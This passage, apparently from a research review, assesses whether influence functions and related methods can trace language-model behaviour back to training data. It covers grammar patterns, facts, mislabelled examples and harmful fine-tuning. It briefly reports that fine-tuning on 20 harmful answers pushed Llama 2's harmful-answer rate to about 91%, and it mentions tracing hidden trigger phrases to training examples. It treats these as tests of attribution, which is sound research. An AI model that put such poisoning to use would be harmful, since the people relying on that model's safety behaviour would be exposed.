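The models were also small by current standards, and Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed for each setting. They did not test methods that follow the training path, such as MAGIC, and the sample of 5 million sentences may have left out relevant text.

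### Removing what the scores select

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the sentences that an expected-answer check counts as misses. They trained five models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used EK-FAC to rank every sentence by its influence on each of 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they excluded the sentences that contain it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data.

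Next, they trained new models without those 60,000 sentences, keeping the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they trained other models without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies, or without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. They measured accuracy on test pairs they had not used for the ranking.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing those selected by BM25, so the influential sentences were not just those with similar vocabulary. The effect was specific to the pattern, since removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those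 selected for another pattern lowered it by 0.3.

Many of the influential sentences matched only part of the target pattern. One test required the model to choose "themselves" after a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive but no relative clause. Across 11 patterns, the influential sentences had a median of 4.7 times as many of the pattern's structural features as random sentences.

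For five patterns, the data also contained at least 60,000 sentences with the pattern itself. Removing a random 60,000 of these did less damage than removing the influential indirect sentences. This may be because other sentences with the pattern remained in the data, which would also explain how an influential sentence without the pattern can matter more than a typical one with it.

This is strong evidence that influence functions can select a group of sentences that affects a behaviour, but much weaker evidence about individual sentences. A loss of 12 points divided equally among 60,000 sentences is 0.0002 points each, far too little to measure by removing one. The largest losses also tended to occur where the original models were least accurate. On one type of question, these models scored 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so removing the sentences may have changed a response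 pattern specific to the test's sentence templates. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed.

### Poor results after fine-tuning

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports poor results for influence functions on three fine-tuning tasks with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 billion weights. Attribution should be easier in fine-tuning than in pretraining because the datasets are much smaller.

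In one task, they fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 20 harmful answers and some harmless ones. The harmful examples as a group caused the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on them raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.24% to 90.95%, while harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%. A good attribution method should therefore trace a harmful answer to the harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked example was harmful. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways to approximate the inverse Hessian.

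| Method | Llama 2, half harmful | Llama 2, 8% harmful | Mistral, half harmful | Mistral, 8% harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients only | 95.0 | 0.1 | 82.5 | 21.2 |
| LiSSA | 95.0 | 0.3 | 82.5 | 21.2 |
| DataInf | 92.5 | 7.3 | 92.5 | 10.0 |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5 | 97.7 | 100 | 96.0 |

Harmful examples made up 8% of the data, so a random pick would be right about 8% of the time. None of the three influence methods did better than that on Llama 2. For one answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Ranking examples by similarity of activations nearly always put a harmful one first, but only 51% of the top 20 were harmful for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

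The other tasks were matching test items to training examples of the same class, and tracing a hidden trigger phrase to the training examples that contained it. Activation similarity did better on both, although all the methods did well on a set of arithmetic problems. Examples of the same class did not necessarily influence the model most, so the class test is weaker evidence than the test with harmful examples.

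Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the failures:

- **Damping.** If damping is large compared with most of the curvature, the inverse Hessian becomes close to a constant, and the method reduces to comparing gradients. This fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and gradients only.
- **Convergence.** It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has reached a minimum, and the scores changed a lot from one checkpoint to another.
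- **Weight changes.** Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far from the original model, although only one changed its safety behaviour.

The argument about weight changes is the weakest, because influence scores depend on the direction of a weight change as well as its size. A simpler problem may also have contributed. The basic gradient comparison Li and colleagues describe does not divide gradients by their length, and doing so made a large difference in one of the tests by Akyürek and colleagues.

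Vitel and Chhabra (2025) offer a partial defence in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They point out that Li and colleagues used default settings, which average the scores over all layers, and argue that choosing layers and combining scores differently can improve the results. Their main experiments concern a different task, finding mislabelled examples in text classification. They added wrong labels to the data, fine-tuned a model, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and fine-tuned again.

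On Mistral 7B, accuracy was 10–15% higher when the training examples to remove were chosen using scores from the best layers rather than the worst. The best were usually early or middle attention layers, and the worst was usually the final classification layer. For larger models, this contradicts an earlier recommendation to use the embedding layer. Letting each layer and test example vote on which training examples to remove often worked better than averaging their scores, because it kept a few very large scores from dominating the result.

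On Llama-3.2 1B, however, when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the influence scores, removing examples by score did no better than removing them at random, whichever layer they used. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so the method classed many of them as especially helpful. This defence of influence functions shows that default settings can make them look worse than they are, but it does not show that they would have succeeded on the tasks in the study by Li and colleagues with better settings.

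### Exact text matching

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from one of the OLMo models and finds passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. The tool does not estimate how much those passages influenced the answer. It searches several trillion tokens in real time, from pretraining and later stages of training.

A match is reliable evidence that the words occur in the training data, and a user can read the surrounding document to check a claim. But a match does not show that the document caused the answer, because a common phrase can match documents that had no effect on the answer.

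A missing match does not rule out influence either, because paraphrases, translations and texts that only imply the fact share no long run of words with the answer.

### Results by task

| Task | How well it works | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding exact wording in public training data | Well, with text matching | *OLMoTrace* searches the full training data of OLMo models |
| Tracing a newly learned, invented fact to a group of examples | Well | Akyürek and colleagues: TracIn ranked a correct example first for every question, from a preselected list |
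| Selecting a large group of sentences that affects a grammatical pattern | Well in small models | Dai and colleagues: removing the group cost a median of about 12 points more than removing random sentences |
| Finding sentences that state a real fact | Partly; BM25 did better | Akyürek and colleagues: TracIn scored 48.6 and BM25 77.6 |
| Finding sentences with a property that retraining showed to matter | Partly | Sindlinger and colleagues: best precision of 30–86% for grammar and 26–35% for facts |
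| Finding mislabelled examples | Partly; depends on the model and layer | Vitel and Chhabra: clear differences between layers on Mistral 7B, but no gain over random removal on Llama-3.2 1B with averaged scores |
| Finding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones | Poorly with default influence methods | Li and colleagues: 0.1–7.3% accuracy on Llama 2 with 8% harmful examples |
| Naming one pretraining document as the cause of an answer | Not demonstrated | Dai and colleagues confirmed effects only for groups of 60,000 sentences, and more than half of the learned facts survived without their supporting sentences in the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues |
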